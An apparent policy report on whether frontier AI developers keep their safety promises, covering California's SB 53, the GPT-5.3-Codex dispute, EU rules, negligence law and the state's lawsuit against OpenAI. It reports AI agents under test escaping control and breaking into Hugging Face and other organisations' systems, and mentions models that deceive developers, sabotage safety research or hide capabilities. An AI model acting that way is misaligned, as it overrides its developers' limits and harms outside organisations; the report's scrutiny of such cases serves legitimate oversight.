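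Employees can tell better than outsiders whether a company is keeping its promises. They can also help it keep them, and Karnofsky said Anthropic's public goal on jailbreaks got staff to cooperate. Speaking up about a broken promise is harder. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers found that several companies' conduct didn't match their policies, and singled out Meta for enforcing an agreement not to criticize the company. In October 2025, a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. Fifteen current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, but none of those companies' leaders did.

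Customers reward companies for keeping some promises. All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since buyers want to know what a product does. But keeping a promise can also lose a company business. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic lost the contract when it refused over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

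The idea that insurers and investors could hold companies to their safety promises rests mostly on theory. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer with poor security, and an investor could use the published scores to judge a company's exposure to risk. None of the three scoring studies measured whether either happens. But investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so a safety promise repeated in one may carry a penalty.

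Governments can also apply pressure without passing a law. At the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only signatories of the 2023 commitments with agreements that let the US government test their models directly. In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Google and Microsoft had promised to work toward sharing information with governments almost three years earlier. They signed when the administration was taking a new interest in safety, which suggests that its attention influenced them more than their original promise had.

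### Cost or visibility?

Companies most often kept promises to publish information or join a group. All 16 White House signatories reported what their models could do and belonged to a forum for sharing information, and 15 listed uses for which their models were unsuitable. Companies did much worse on promises to let outsiders examine their work, and the large developers have retreated from promises to stop work.

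One explanation is that companies keep the promises other people can see. The scores seem to support this, but partly because Wang and colleagues could give points only for what companies had made public. A promise kept in private therefore scored the same as one the company ignored.

The 2023 commitment on public reporting allows a fairer test because it covered two kinds of report, and anyone can check whether either was published. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published the results of safety evaluations. A report on capabilities also serves as advertising, whereas a safety evaluation takes work and may produce bad news. Some of the other 11 companies didn't build frontier models and may have had little to evaluate, but Microsoft was also among the 11.

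Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their pledges to pause, even though the pledges were highly visible. Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also reversed their bans on military uses of their models, despite the publicity. In both cases, keeping the promise would have meant giving up business.

Cost is therefore a better explanation than visibility for which promises companies kept, if we count lost sales and subtract any commercial benefit. But some cases don't fit. Mistral and Z.ai didn't write a framework, although doing so would have been cheap. Large companies could easily afford to reward people who report flaws in their models, yet half of the White House signatories showed no sign of doing so. And Anthropic kept its limits on military use even though it lost a government contract as a result.

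Visibility seems to affect how a company gives up a promise more than whether it does. Anthropic had to rewrite its policy openly and defend the change. A developer that quietly let its security slip would not have had to explain itself, because few outsiders would have known. A voluntary promise to protect weights from the most capable states is harder to rely on, because the protection is expensive and outsiders can hardly observe it.

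## What changes when the law holds companies to their own promises?

Since January 1, 2026, a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework also breaks California law. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) introduced a penalty for breaking such promises, but it lets each company decide what to promise.

### How SB 53 works

The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, counting their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), as recorded in the AGORA database of AI laws, such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably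 contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping control.

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including which capabilities it treats as dangerous, when it uses outside evaluators and how it manages models that only its own staff use. One of the ten is how it protects unreleased model weights from outsiders and insiders, but the act does not specify which thieves the company must be able to stop. A developer could comply by describing SL2 security and then providing it. Staff of the California State Assembly noted that an earlier version of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans", and the legislature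 kept that approach.

A company may also change its framework whenever it likes. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Nobody has to approve the justification, and the wording seems to let a company act on a weaker rule for up to 30 days before telling the public. A company can therefore lawfully drop a promise, but it can't lawfully ignore one that is still in its framework.

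The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages that risk, and about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Companies may remove sensitive details from what they publish, including details that would help a thief, but they must say what kind of information they removed and keep the original for five years.

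Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. The act requires no audits. Legislators removed a clause that would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The state relies instead on what companies publish, on summaries they send it about the risks of models in internal use, and on reports from employees. A developer may not retaliate against employees who report a violation if they work on critical safety risks.

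Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government copied the weights and used them quietly, the company would probably not have to report it, even if it found out.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of SB 53 came five weeks after it took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, treats it as having "High" capability in cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. A model at that level could, for example, carry out a whole cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but could not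 rule it out because the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to be in place before the company releases a model at this level. Some are meant to stop people from using the model to hack. Others, known as misalignment safeguards, are meant to protect against the model itself, in case it deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards.

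Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework, although the company admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had tried to clarify the wording in the model's safety report, where it wrote that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy in its tests and that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it was relying on indirect tests until it could develop better ones.

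The critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had read the documents, wrote that the requirement didn't look ambiguous to him. The bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account of the affair. On autonomy, the Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

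This last argument is good because SB 53 makes it easy to clarify a rule. OpenAI could have added the words "in conjunction with long-range autonomy" to its framework and published a short justification. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the episode embarrassing because the act lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

The attorney general would still have had to prove a violation. The good-faith exemption covers statements, so a sincere misreading might excuse what OpenAI said about its compliance. As the act is written, it would not excuse a failure to comply. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and they might treat a framework the same way. But they are also reluctant to penalize anyone for breaking a rule that gave no clear warning. No court appears to have considered how these principles apply to a rule that the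 accused company wrote for itself.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public action under SB 53 over the model seems to have followed by early December. In July, some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same type of safeguard for models it was using internally on a large scale, Fortune (2026) reported. When the state sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face, it used nuisance and unfair competition law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

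Other companies' frameworks lead to similar arguments. Google promises to run new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". On February 12, it released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later added that it had run additional evaluations.

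A company may dispute whether a rule applies even when the rule sets an exact limit. In August 2025, before SB 53 was in force, xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. By Gallagher's account, a week later xAI released a model that scored 71.9% and said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

### Why Anthropic keeps two documents

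When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalize what the company and many of its competitors already did, and would back their commitments with monetary penalties. In December 2025, it added that under the new law companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" (quoted in Wu, 2025, *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*).

Anthropic wrote a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, as its framework under the act, although it could have used its Responsible Scaling Policy. It announced the new framework on December 19. Anthropic explains on its voluntary commitments page that the compliance framework serves SB 53 and other legal requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and describes what the company thinks best practice should be, even where this goes beyond the law or differs from it.

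There are sensible reasons to keep a company's voluntary policy separate from its legal framework. A voluntary policy can include goals that the company might miss despite a serious effort, such as Anthropic's goal for finding jailbreaks. In a legal framework, missing such a goal could count as a violation. A separate legal document can also follow the act's list of subjects, and the company can update it when another state passes a similar law without changing its voluntary policy.

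Gallagher, whose organization campaigns for stricter rules, is less charitable. She says the compliance framework is much thinner than the voluntary policy and sets out levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. If she is right, the law can hold Anthropic only to its vague promises, not its detailed ones. Anthropic says the document does explain its approach to safeguards, including how it protects model weights, but a company can explain its approach without committing to much.

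Anthropic dropped its voluntary promise to pause two months after announcing the compliance framework. Keeping the promise outside that framework probably made little difference here. Anthropic could still have removed it from the framework by publishing a justification, and it published its reasons anyway.

The separation would matter more if a company secretly broke a promise that was still in its voluntary policy. Even then, SB 53 might apply, because its ban on misleading statements covers everything a frontier developer says about managing catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy. A developer that claims to have security against state-backed thieves, knowing that it doesn't, could be violating the act even if its compliance framework never mentions such thieves. The attorney general might also argue that a voluntary policy is itself a framework under the act, which defines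 one broadly as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk.

### Do enforceable promises become weaker promises?

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less, and the reason is stronger when a breach would cost more. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of breaking an ambitious promise it is considering, and the attorney general has a 50% chance of discovering a breach. At the maximum fine of $1 million for one violation, the expected cost of making the promise is $100,000.

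The table shows how this changes under other assumptions. All the probabilities are invented, and so is the $50 million for legal fees, lost business and damage to the company's reputation.

| What a discovered breach costs | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| One maximum fine | 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million | $100,000 |
| A maximum fine for each of 90 days | 0.2 × 0.5 × $90 million | $9 million |
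| One maximum fine and $50 million in other losses | 0.2 × 0.5 × $51 million | $5.1 million |
| The same losses, but with a promise so vague that the chance of breaking it is 1% | 0.01 × 0.5 × $51 million | $255,000 |

The act covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so an expected fine of $100,000 is less than 0.02% of a year's revenue for even the smallest of them. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. No company of this size would give up a promise it considered worthwhile to avoid one such fine.

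The fine could be larger if each day of a breach counted separately, but SB 53 doesn't define what counts as a single violation, and a court may have to decide. Litigation and reputation are more plausible reasons than the fine for a company to write vaguely. In the example, vague wording saves the company almost $5 million. It would have saved much of that without SB 53, since breaking a voluntary promise could already lose a company its customers' trust. The act adds the risk of a lawsuit in which the company has to hand over internal documents and a judge may publicly find that it broke its word.

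However, a fine too small to discourage ambitious promises is also too small to make companies keep them. If a company has a 50% chance of being caught, a single maximum fine of $1 million deters a breach only when the breach would save the company less than $500,000. Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves costs far more than that.

Scoring the same companies' frameworks before and after January 2026 would be the best test of whether the law has weakened their promises. SaferAI's December 2025 scores would make a good baseline, but nobody seems to have published matching scores for the frameworks now in force.

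The available evidence is mixed. Anthropic's two documents support the claim, because the company chose to keep its detailed policy out of the promises the state could enforce. But Anthropic weakened that voluntary policy for other reasons, and had started to do so before the act existed. Meta had published a more detailed framework by July 2026, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. Many frameworks were already vague before any law could hold companies to them.

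The act may also have strengthened some promises by requiring companies to address subjects they had neglected. Companies scored weakly on governance in SaferAI's ratings, and the act now requires large developers to describe the internal practices that ensure they follow their frameworks. So it is too early to say that enforcement has made promises weaker overall. Anthropic's case supports only the narrower conclusion that a company may respond to enforcement by keeping its most ambitious promises in a document it considers voluntary.

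### New York, Illinois and the Federal Trade Commission

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, her office said companies would have 72 hours to report an incident and would face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a repeat offender in the example above, the expected fine would be $300,000, which is still trivial for a frontier developer. The law's new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services could matter more, because its job will be to assess these companies.

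Illinois went further in SB 315 by requiring independent audits. An audit makes a breach more likely to be discovered. If it raised the chance from 50% to 90%, the expected fine in the example would rise only from $100,000 to $180,000, but the state would learn about problems that outsiders can't see. Audits are particularly useful for weight security, since an auditor can examine access controls that a company can't safely publish.

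Audits are less useful when the promises they check are weak. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because in her view the company designed the framework to be easy to pass. An audit can also confirm that a company kept a promise of SL2 security without showing that SL2 is enough.

The Federal Trade Commission could act on promises that companies make outside these frameworks. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices, and the commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Since the late 1990s, the commission has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, often when no other law required them to promise privacy. A voluntary safety policy is similar, because the company chooses what to promise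 and the law punishes it for misleading people.

Deception law doesn't fit safety promises perfectly. A promise to guard model weights mostly protects people who have never bought anything from the company, so the commission might struggle to show that the promise affected consumers' choices. A first deception case also usually ends with an order to stop, and the company faces civil penalties only if it breaks the order. But those penalties can be much larger than California's. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated an earlier privacy order.

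On September 30, 2026, an official at the commission confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The investigation could concern something other than broken promises, and it doesn't mean the commission has found wrongdoing.

### Has federal law displaced the state laws?

As of early December 2026, federal law has not overridden SB 53. A valid federal statute can override state law, and SB 53 provides that it gives way if one does. But none of the main attempts to override state AI laws over the past year was a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

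In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework for a single, minimally burdensome national standard. The Federal Trade Commission then voted in July to seek comment on a proposed policy statement, in which it argues that federal regulation overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state laws.

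Congress does have that authority. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas. Two of them, risk transparency and incident reporting, are the core of SB 53, and the third is outside auditing, which Illinois requires. On November 19, Trahan proposed letting state laws survive if they are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This test would be hard to apply to SB 53, because the protection the act provides depends on what each company has promised.

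Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) finds it unclear what they will do about AI. At a debate in Washington on December 1, an industry representative asked for one national standard, while a privacy advocate wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. But they and a Utah legislator agreed that AI needs more oversight, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

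### California considers writing the standard itself

California may soon stop letting companies decide what these standards contain. In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of the ideas came from SB 1047, a bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

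The agencies' recommendations appeared in mid-November. The main one is that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards for all AI developers (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

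Under a California proposal, state officials could order a company to shut down a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report.

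State-licensed private organizations would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four outside experts who advised on the recommendations, earlier proposed a similar system with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, the government decides what results it wants, and licensed private bodies compete to develop the technical methods.

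Private auditors may want the companies they examine to hire them again. At a state senate hearing in October, a METR employee said auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers. The recommendations therefore call for the state to consider assigning auditors itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recommendations would also protect whistleblowers who are contractors or former employees and cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

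None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7, but Newsom is about to leave office, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, would probably decide whether to sign them.

A few days before the recommendations came out, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a detailed defense of the thinking behind SB 53. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues argue that legislators face a dilemma. If they fix the rules too early, they may entrench bad ones, because AI changes so quickly. If they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions while the state collects evidence and checks what they say. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues don't think this is enough for the long run. They want California to improve its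 capacity for evaluating models, to make sure it hears about serious incidents and to prepare for AI that automates AI research. (One of the writers has since moved to Anthropic and an adviser to OpenAI, as the report discloses.)

Their argument is reasonable for risks that produce warning signs, as the summer's break-ins did. It is weaker for the theft of model weights, which no later law can undo and which SB 53 mostly doesn't require companies to report.

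State standards could require every large developer to stop particular kinds of thieves, whatever the company would have promised. But California would have to decide how much to demand, and a standard limited to what auditors can readily check might go no higher than SL3.

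## Can the law enforce a general duty to be safe?

California could demand more than SL3 without listing specific controls. A statute can impose a general duty, which states an aim, such as taking reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, and leaves a court or regulator to decide what that required of a particular company. Courts have enforced general duties against drivers, doctors and factory owners since the 19th century, so legislators have more options than a checklist or an unenforceable ideal.

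### The tugs without radios

The most familiar general duty comes from negligence law, which requires people who carelessly injure others to pay for the damage. Legislatures don't have to list every way of being careless.

In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the US east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, and other tugs that heard them had taken shelter, but these two had no working radios. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, so the owner could say it had followed normal industry practice.

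In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but thought a whole industry could fall behind in adopting "new and available devices". He wrote that courts ultimately decide what care requires, and that some precautions matter so much that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

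By the same reasoning, a developer that let a thief copy its weights couldn't defend itself merely by showing that its competitors had also stopped at SL3. This partly answers the worry that enforceable standards drift toward whatever companies already do. But the tug owner could have bought radios cheaply, and Hand's reasoning wouldn't make a developer liable for failing to take a precaution that isn't available yet, such as using a chip that nobody has designed.

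In "The Path to *The T.J. Hooper*" (1992), the legal scholar Richard Epstein criticized the decision. He argued that when people deal with each other by contract, as barge owners did with tug companies, their customs usually reflect a sensible bargain about precautions, and judges should respect it. Even if he is right about tugs, his argument doesn't help AI developers much, because most of the people a stolen model might hurt never bargained with the developer.

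### What counts as reasonable

Hand later proposed a formula for reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Under the formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent when its cost, *B*, is less than *P* × *L*, where *P* is the probability of harm without the precaution and *L* is the loss if the harm occurs. Many precautions only make harm less likely, and for those *P* is the reduction in probability.

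Suppose a security measure costs $10 million and lowers the probability of a catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. A developer who omits it is negligent only if the catastrophe would cause more than $10 billion in losses, because only then does the measure prevent an expected loss greater than its cost. If the catastrophe would cause $1 billion in losses, the measure prevents an expected loss of $1 million, so the developer does not have to take it. At $100 billion, the expected loss prevented rises to $100 million, and the developer is negligent without the measure.

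The wording of the law and the price of the measure are the same in both cases, and only the danger is different. A general duty therefore becomes stricter without amendment as models become more dangerous, whereas a list of controls has to be updated.

The formula can be useful even though nobody knows these probabilities precisely. Suppose one expert thinks the measure lowers the probability by 1 in 1,000 and another thinks it lowers it by only 1 in 100,000. Weighted equally, their estimates average about 1 in 2,000. Reducing the chance of a $100 billion loss by that much is worth about $50 million, five times what the measure costs. In a trial, though, the injured people would have to prove their case, and a jury might distrust estimates about a kind of disaster that has never happened.

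Hand's formula also requires less than an ideal principle such as keeping the risk of catastrophe very low. A company may take every precaution whose burden is less than the expected harm it prevents and still leave a serious risk. As the economist and legal scholar Steven Shavell pointed out in "Strict Liability versus Negligence" (1980), courts in negligence cases usually examine how carefully someone did something, not whether they should have done less of it. A developer that used every available protection but could reach only SL4 might not be negligent, even if its weights needed SL5 and safety required it to wait before creating them.

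### When the damage exceeds what a company owns

A company can't pay more than it owns. Shavell examined the consequences in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986). A $5 billion catastrophe and a $100 billion one would each bankrupt a company with $5 billion in assets, so it may spend too little on preventing the larger one.

How much this matters depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, while under negligence it pays only if it was careless. Suppose the $10 million measure lowers the probability of a $100 billion catastrophe from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The table shows what companies of different sizes would expect to pay, including the cost of the measure.

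| Company's assets | Without the measure, under either rule | With the measure, under strict liability | With the measure, under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $6 million | $14 million | $10 million |
| $5 billion | $15 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| $50 billion | $150 million | $110 million | $10 million |

Under either rule, the largest company saves money by taking the measure and the smallest saves money by skipping it. The $5 billion company takes it only under negligence, because being careful then frees it from all liability.

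This advantage depends on how courts treat causation. In the table, a careless company pays for any catastrophe that follows. If it pays only for catastrophes the measure would have prevented, skipping the measure costs the $5 billion company an expected $5 million, and carelessness is again cheaper.

A company's duty doesn't depend on how much it can pay. Hand's formula uses the full $100 billion loss, so a court would find the $2 billion company just as negligent as the $50 billion one, though the smaller company's victims would recover at most two cents on the dollar. Sager similarly argued that a weak remedy doesn't reduce what a constitutional norm requires.

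Legislators can improve the remedy without changing the duty. They could require developers to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets, or send inspectors before anything goes wrong. In "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes extra damages when a company causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the larger risk while it was still solvent.

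A state can also sue the people in charge. Florida's lawsuit over harm to ChatGPT users names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, and two of its ten counts are for negligence, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Altman could not pay for a catastrophe either, but personal liability may affect an executive's decisions even when the company's bankruptcy would not.

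### Who works out the details, and when?

In "Rules Versus Standards" (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared detailed laws with open-ended ones. Kaplow calls a speed limit of 55 miles per hour a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed a standard, meaning a general duty. The two could require the same speed on a given road, but they differ in when someone works out that speed. A legislature or agency sets the speed limit before anyone drives. Under the general duty, a court decides afterward what speed was reasonable, so drivers have to predict its decision.

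A detailed rule costs more to write than a general duty but less to apply. Suppose a rule on AI security costs $5 million to research and write, while a general duty adds $100,000 in legal advice and litigation to each decision. The rule is cheaper if it will govern more than 50 decisions before it goes out of date. Rules therefore suit common, repetitive conduct, and general duties suit rare or varied conduct.

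Frontier AI has some problems that suit a general duty and some that suit detailed rules. Few companies train the most capable models, and methods change quickly, so a detailed rule about how to test a model for dangerous abilities might become outdated before it had been useful enough to justify writing it. Basic security measures, such as multifactor authentication and access logs, work in much the same way everywhere, so it would be wasteful for a court to consider from scratch whether a developer should have had them.

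Waiting for a court is also a problem when the harm can't be reversed, as when model weights are stolen, and a theft that nobody discovers never reaches a court. A legislature can reduce this problem by enacting the general duty itself and having a regulator supply the details before anyone gets hurt.

### The European Union's approach

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, works this way. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. They must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the article doesn't specify what level of security is adequate.

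Harmonised standards will eventually supply much of the detail. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and regulators presume that a company following them complies with the law. Until the standards are ready, companies can use the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A company that follows neither must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

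Under the Code, each signatory defines its own levels of risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and explains which levels it considers acceptable and why; the Code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. The levels must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has already reached. The signatory must also leave a safety margin, since its tests may miss something. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it can't develop the model further or release it until it has reduced the risk.

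Signatories have to state which attackers their security against theft is meant to stop. The list must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company should expect, given what its models can do. A company whose model would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service could struggle to explain why it had left that service out.

Companies therefore choose much of the content themselves, as they do under SB 53. But the Commission can reject their choices. A signatory that sets a lax limit on risk may follow the Code's procedure and still fail to mitigate systemic risk as Article 55 requires. In California, nobody has the power to reject a company's framework as too weak.

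Meta refused to sign the Code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese developer was among the original signatories. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55, which applies to every provider that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the provider is based. Signing only makes it easier to show compliance. But the act may not cover a model that a company keeps entirely for its own use, and several of the incidents of 2026 involved models that were still in testing.

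The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million. If the company has a 50% chance of being caught, that fine deters any breach that would save it less than $300 million, compared with $500,000 for a single fine under SB 53.

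As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined any AI developer under these powers. It may have acted privately, since it can request information without announcing it. A fine within four months would also have been unusually fast. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, almost two years after opening its case. Developers also have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

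### California's suit against OpenAI

California is now trying to enforce general duties that legislators wrote long before frontier AI existed. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing.

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, including the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state claims that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models and allowed its agents to enter other organizations' systems without permission, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

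The other is the state's public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to International Business Times UK, California argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online could outweigh its value to society. This resembles Hand's comparison of the burden of a precaution with the loss it would prevent.

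SB 53 is not one of the two grounds, but it could still come into the case because California courts let the state treat a breach of another law as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53 prohibits this kind of conduct when the policy is part of a company's published framework, but the complaint uses the allegation to support its claim that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading.

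Under SB 53, the main issue would be whether OpenAI had followed its own plan. The general laws let Bonta go further, and he argues in the complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses and too little oversight. If a court agrees, OpenAI could be liable even for testing that its own policies allowed.

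The fines could be small. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 incidents in which agents it was testing escaped its control, though these aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit, the fines would total $400,000, less than one maximum fine under SB 53.

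OpenAI could owe far more than $400,000 if a court counted every misleading statement that reached a customer. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based mostly on a count of individual marketing communications about its pelvic mesh implants.

A court order could matter more than the fines. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

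OpenAI holds most of the evidence the state needs to prove its case. The complaint accuses the company of thwarting the investigation by refusing to describe every incident it knew of. It alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). A regulator that can routinely inspect a company, as the European Commission can, doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit to learn about such incidents.

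OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. He told CBS News that the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions.

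This was a statement to the press, not a legal defense. In court, the point about other labs would resemble the tug owner's, and could be rejected for Hand's reason. It would be more persuasive as evidence about feasibility, because if every lab is struggling to control its agents, perhaps nobody yet knows how. But the state can argue that OpenAI should have tested its models somewhere more secure, or postponed the tests, without showing that OpenAI could have made them obedient.

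Other developers may also have to defend themselves. Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies on the same law as Bonta's first claim. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance.

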